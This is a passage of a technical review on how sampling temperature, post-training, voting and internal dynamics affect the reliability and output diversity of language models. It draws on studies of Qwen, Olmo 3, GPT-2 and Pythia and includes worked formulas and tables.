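An agent that refunds an order should do it correctly every time, but someone who asks for ten story ideas doesn't want the same idea ten times. In their 2025 paper on chaos in a Qwen model, Li and colleagues trace this apparent conflict to how differences change between layers. Small differences grow where their quasi-Lyapunov exponent is positive, and they suggest that this may give the model its capacity for creativity. Similar inputs lead to similar outputs where the exponent is negative, which they associate with generalization and abstraction. If the exponent were negative everywhere, the model would suit tasks that need dependable generalization, but its answers would be less varied. They also attribute invented facts to small deviations that grow unchecked. They propose "chaos control", a set of constraints on the model's internal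 dynamics, to balance creative reasoning with logical reliability.

Their experiments measured only the spread of small changes and accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not creativity, so this link is a hypothesis.

### Creativity, diversity and sensitivity

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, use the common definition that something is creative if it is both novel and useful. They count a story as useful if its sentences fit together and a reader can follow the plot. A program that prints random letters produces very diverse output, but none of it is useful. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* makes the same point and adds that creativity requires diversity. Exploring many ideas does require diversity, but a model that found one original proof and repeated it every time would still have produced something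 creative.

Diversity also differs from sensitivity. Suppose the logits of the top two tokens differ by 0.5, and a small change to the prompt shifts this gap to −0.1. If there are no other candidates, the probability of the token that was originally ahead is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

where g is the gap and T the temperature.

| Temperature | Probability with a gap of 0.5 | Probability with a gap of −0.1 | Chance that two runs of the original prompt agree |
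|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 49% | 51% |
| 1 | 62% | 48% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 27% | 99% |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

As with "+" and "−" in the first section, the change only moderately alters the mix of outputs at a temperature of 1 but reverses the choice under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the output more repeatable but, at this near-tie, also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

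Where one token has a large lead, a lower temperature makes the output less sensitive. If the gap shrinks from 5.0 to 4.4, the second token's probability rises from 0.7% to 1.2% at a temperature of 1, but greedy decoding never chooses it. The slope of the formula covers both cases:

dp/dg = p(1 − p) / T

At an exact tie this is 1/(4T), so a tiny shift in the gap has ten times the effect at a temperature of 0.1 that it has at 1. When one token is well ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T grows, and the effect disappears. The continuous feedback loop that Jones studied behaves the same way.

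Varied output can still be repeatable. Sampling software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the computer does its arithmetic in a fixed order, the same seed always gives the same text for a given prompt, while a new seed can give different text.

### What temperature does to stories and answers

Many people describe temperature as a model's creativity setting. To test this, Peeperkorn and colleagues gave Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from 2023, the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. Thirty-six people rated 31 of the stories on five-point scales, judging novelty against the story the model wrote when it always chose the most likely next token. Raising the temperature by 1 increased the novelty rating by 0.31 points and made the stories 0.24 points harder to follow.

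Both effects are small, and the raters often disagreed about novelty. A high novelty score also meant only that a story differed from the model's usual one, which is easier than differing from the stories people have written. The software limited the model to the 50 most probable tokens at each step, and without that limit the text would probably have deteriorated faster at high temperatures.

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 100 multiple-choice questions, with ten attempts at each. They found no significant change in any model's accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1, although most of the models became slightly less accurate. Their statistical test did not account for the use of the same questions at every temperature, so it could have missed a small decline. Above 1, GPT-3.5's text soon became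 incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6.

Farid found a much narrower useful temperature range in November 2026, using two old and very small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Each model continued 40 prompts three times at each of 12 temperatures. Farid counted a text as repetitive if it reused four-token sequences more often than 95% of comparable human texts, and as incoherent if it was less predictable to another model than 90% of those texts. The share of texts with neither fault peaked at a temperature of 0.8, at 82% for GPT-2 and 71% for Pythia-160M. It was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9.

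At low temperatures the models got stuck repeating a phrase. The chance of leaving such a loop during one repetition is approximately

r ≈ m exp(−Δ / T)

where Δ is the smallest logit gap between a token in the loop and a rival, and m is the number of rivals with that gap. Each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the context, which makes the model more likely to repeat it again. In GPT-2 the typical gap grew from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth. With a gap of 2.33 and one rival, the chance of escape is about 1% per repetition at a temperature of 0.5 and 5% at 0.8. These loops are neither creative nor reliable, so a temperature that is too low can harm both.

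Farid also gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, the first 18 problems of GSM8K, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for each answer.

| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems solved | 28% | 56% | 61% | 22% | 22% |

The model did best at a temperature of 0.6, the developer's recommended value, where it solved 11 of the 18 problems (61%). At 0.2 it solved five (28%), because it kept rewording the same step and ran out of tokens on the other 13. Chance could explain the difference between these two scores (p = 0.09). The drop from 0.6 to 1.0 is better supported (p = 0.04), but it is not significant after correcting for the comparison of several temperatures.

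The peak in accuracy may disappear when models can use more tokens to reason. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), average accuracy on four sets of competition problems stayed between 64.3% and 66.0% at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.2, with answers of about 17,700 tokens. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate temperatures beat greedy decoding, but only by 50 correct answers to 49, out of 156.

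There is better evidence that greedy decoding can harm a model that is prone to loops. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per parameter. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased its accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and reduced the share of answers with loops from 28.8% to 18.0%. A smaller model compressed in the same way solved about 16% to 17% of problems at either temperature. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly because of the risk of loops.

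Without a chain of thought, lower temperatures still tend to work better. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that accuracy on engineering tasks fell as the temperature rose from 0 to 1 in most models tested, but hardly changed in two Gemma 4 models.

### How training narrows the range of answers

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, often wanders off the subject. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions, but this post-training also makes its answers more alike. One example is a recurring character in models' stories, a lighthouse keeper called Elias, who is the subject of *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026). According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

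Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity across the training stages of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from every stage. The Think and Instruct versions first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally received rewards for things such as correct solutions. The RL-Zero versions had only the reward stage. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

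| Version | Imitation | Better and worse answers | Rewards | Diversity left | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% | 93% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% | 80% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% | 50–61% |

The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems, so the most accurate version had also lost much of its diversity. Think was trained on about 2.3 million solutions from just two other models, which probably explains its sharp early loss of diversity. Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to be the cause, because when Karouzos and colleagues suppressed it, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 points but the answers were no more diverse.

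Some of the lost diversity had no value because it came from wrong answers, which differ from right ones and from each other. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained, so by this measure most of the drop came from the model writing fewer broken programs. By a separate measure of program structure, however, correct programs had become more alike. On maths problems, 57% to 64% of the drop remained, and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% did.

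For stories, the loss of diversity is a drawback. Diversity fell by 63% in both Think and Instruct, although a judging model rated their stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of the diversity, but its stories were rated better than the base model's only about half the time.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the narrowing to the people who rate answers for training, who tend to favour familiar text. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, focus on the example answers used in training. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. A larger model can match its training examples more closely, so if those examples cover few subjects, it learns that narrow range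 along with the better style.

### Restoring the range without losing accuracy

Springer and colleagues found a way to teach a model the style without the narrow range of subjects. During initial training, they put tags before each passage giving details such as its topic, its location and the names in it. They included tags in post-training too, but trained the model only on the answers that followed them, so its range of tags stayed broad. Given a request, the model first writes tags and then an answer that fits them.

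The table compares 2.5-billion-parameter models with and without this method. Story diversity is the average entropy (a measure of variety) across eight features, such as genre and location.

| Model | Story diversity | Average on nine knowledge and reasoning tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.56 | not reported | not reported |
| Ordinary post-training | 6.88 | 62.4% | 35.4% |
| Post-training with tags | 8.30 | 62.3% | 36.4% |

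The tags recovered 1.42 of the 1.68 points of lost diversity, or about 85%, and accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that accuracy doesn't require the narrowing, at least in small models that solve about a third of school maths problems. It is weaker evidence about creativity. One of the more diverse stories begins with a soaring crime rate and "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field", which is unusual for a fairy tale but not obviously better. The method has to begin during the initial training, so it can't repair an existing model.

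Other methods work on models that are already trained. Zhang and colleagues ask the model to write several answers and state how probable each one is, which brings out less typical answers without retraining. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) changes the model's parameters directly. On a test that asks for unrelated words, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and the method cut this by 10.2 percentage points. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards a model for writing groups of stories that differ from each other and still meet a basic standard.

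Prompting alone may not make a model's outputs as diverse as the base model's. When Springer and colleagues asked for several varied stories in one conversation, diversity rose but stayed below the base model's. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts or sampling did little to diversify book reviews and code.

### How voting turns diversity into reliability

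A model can also use varied answers to become more reliable, by solving a problem several times and giving its most common answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each of five independent attempts has a chance p of being right. The majority is right with probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a question has two possible answers and each of five independent attempts has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each attempt has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time, because voting makes the more common answer win more often, even when that answer is wrong. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If 40% of attempts are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong answers, a large enough vote will almost always be right.

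The gain from taking a majority vote over five attempts depends on how the mistakes are distributed over the questions. A model with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly improves to 84%, but one that always gets the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong gains nothing. The attempts must also vary, because repeating the same answer adds no information.

In Karouzos and colleagues' experiment, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points, but Think's by only 0.4. They attribute this to the lack of variety among Think's correct answers, but Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. Two other versions make a fairer comparison, because both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one whose correct answers were twice as diverse gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

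The base model with 16 votes was still less accurate than Think with one attempt, so on these problems training improved reliability more than voting did. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that many people get wrong, voting made every version less accurate. The most common answer was often the misconception the question was meant to expose.

When answers can be checked, one correct attempt is enough. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.2% for Instruct. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% at least once and Think 95.7%. Instruct, though less reliable, was therefore more useful for someone who can run the tests and keep a program that passes. Varying the temperature can also help. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models solved different hard problems at different temperatures, while more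 attempts at a single temperature eventually stopped helping.

Voting over repeated runs of the same prompt doesn't correct sensitivity to wording. Model B in the first section would give the same wrong answer in every run, so only a vote across different versions of the prompt could correct the error.

### The edge of chaos

Li and colleagues connect their theory to the edge-of-chaos hypothesis, which holds that a system processes information best near the boundary between order and chaos. In a strongly ordered system, different inputs soon lead to the same state, so the system loses information about them. In a strongly chaotic system, tiny irrelevant differences come to dominate its behavior. Near the boundary, a system can preserve differences between inputs without being overwhelmed by noise.

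The best-established version concerns networks before training, when their parameters are still random. Farid's review describes how Poole and colleagues measured the similarity of two inputs by their correlation, which is 1 when the inputs match. In a wide, simple network, the amount by which the correlation falls short of 1 is multiplied at each layer by

χ = σ² × E[φ′(h)²]

Here σ² measures the size of the random parameters, φ′ is the slope of the function that each unit applies to its input h, and E is an average over typical inputs. If χ is 0.9, a shortfall of 0.001 shrinks to 0.000005 after 50 layers, and the inputs become practically indistinguishable. If χ is 1.1, the same shortfall grows to about 0.12. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that very deep networks of this kind can learn only when χ is close to 1. This is strong evidence about how to start training, but it doesn't show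 that a trained language model is more creative near a similar boundary.

Farid's measurements of Pythia-160M do not suggest that training brings a model closer to such a boundary. The average exponent for the whole stack of layers rose from 0.45 before training to 0.58 afterwards, moving further from zero, the boundary between shrinking and growth. This figure is a rough guide because it describes only the most strongly stretched direction and includes the growth in the length of the hidden states.

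Temperature produces something more like a boundary in generated text. Farid cites Nakaishi and colleagues, who found that GPT-2's text was repetitive at low temperatures and incoherent at high ones, with statistical patterns close to those of natural language at the transition. This fits the narrow range of temperatures in Farid's own experiment. But temperature changes how the software picks tokens, not the logits the layers compute for a given text, so the result isn't evidence for Li and colleagues' link between creativity and growth from layer to layer.

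In Jones's continuous loop, chaos makes output less repeatable. Jones ran a small model's loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. However, a repeating loop may just write "is it" over and over, so its stability is of little use.

Farid also tried something close to chaos control, using three methods to get GPT-2 out of repetition.

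- Raising the temperature whenever a loop began cut the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive.
- Going back to the start of a loop and sampling again removed all exact loops, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive.
- Adjusting the temperature continuously made between 21% and 83% of the texts coherent, compared with 82% at the best fixed temperature.

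Farid's explanation is that these methods change only the randomness and leave the repeated text in the context. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* attributes the loss of diversity to the model's hidden states becoming confined to a few directions, so it proposes acting on those states instead. It aims to widen their range, whereas Li and colleagues want to limit how far the states diverge.

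Researchers could test the claimed trade-off between reliability and creativity by limiting how much small prompt differences grow inside a model, then measuring its accuracy on reworded problems and having people rate its stories for novelty and usefulness. They could also train a model to ignore wording, as Sadrieh did, and take the same measurements. If the model became more consistent across wordings and its stories stayed as original as before, its greater reliability would not have made it less creative.

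### Choosing settings for a task

The right amount of variation depends on the task and on whether anyone can check the results.

| Task | What should vary | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| A maths problem with one answer | the method, if anything | use the developer's recommended temperature, and vote if single attempts are often wrong |
| A program with automatic tests | the program | make many attempts and keep one that passes |
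| A question with a popular wrong answer | nothing | check the answer against a source instead of voting |
| A story or a list of ideas | the ideas | use several different prompts and let a person choose |
| A question on which people disagree | the viewpoints | ask for opposing views and check which are missing |
| A result that an auditor must reproduce | nothing between runs | fix the seed and the order of the arithmetic |

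Changing the prompt is likely to do more for the originality of stories and ideas than raising the temperature, since Haase and colleagues found that originality depended more on the prompt than on chance differences between runs.

Many users can't choose the temperature. Akimitsu notes that Microsoft lists it as unsupported for reasoning models on its Azure OpenAI service, and that DeepSeek's reasoning model lets users set it, but the setting has no effect. For such models, the repeated runs in Akimitsu's economics test used the provider's default sampling rather than greedy decoding. Users of these models can still change the prompt, ask for more answers and decide how to choose between them.
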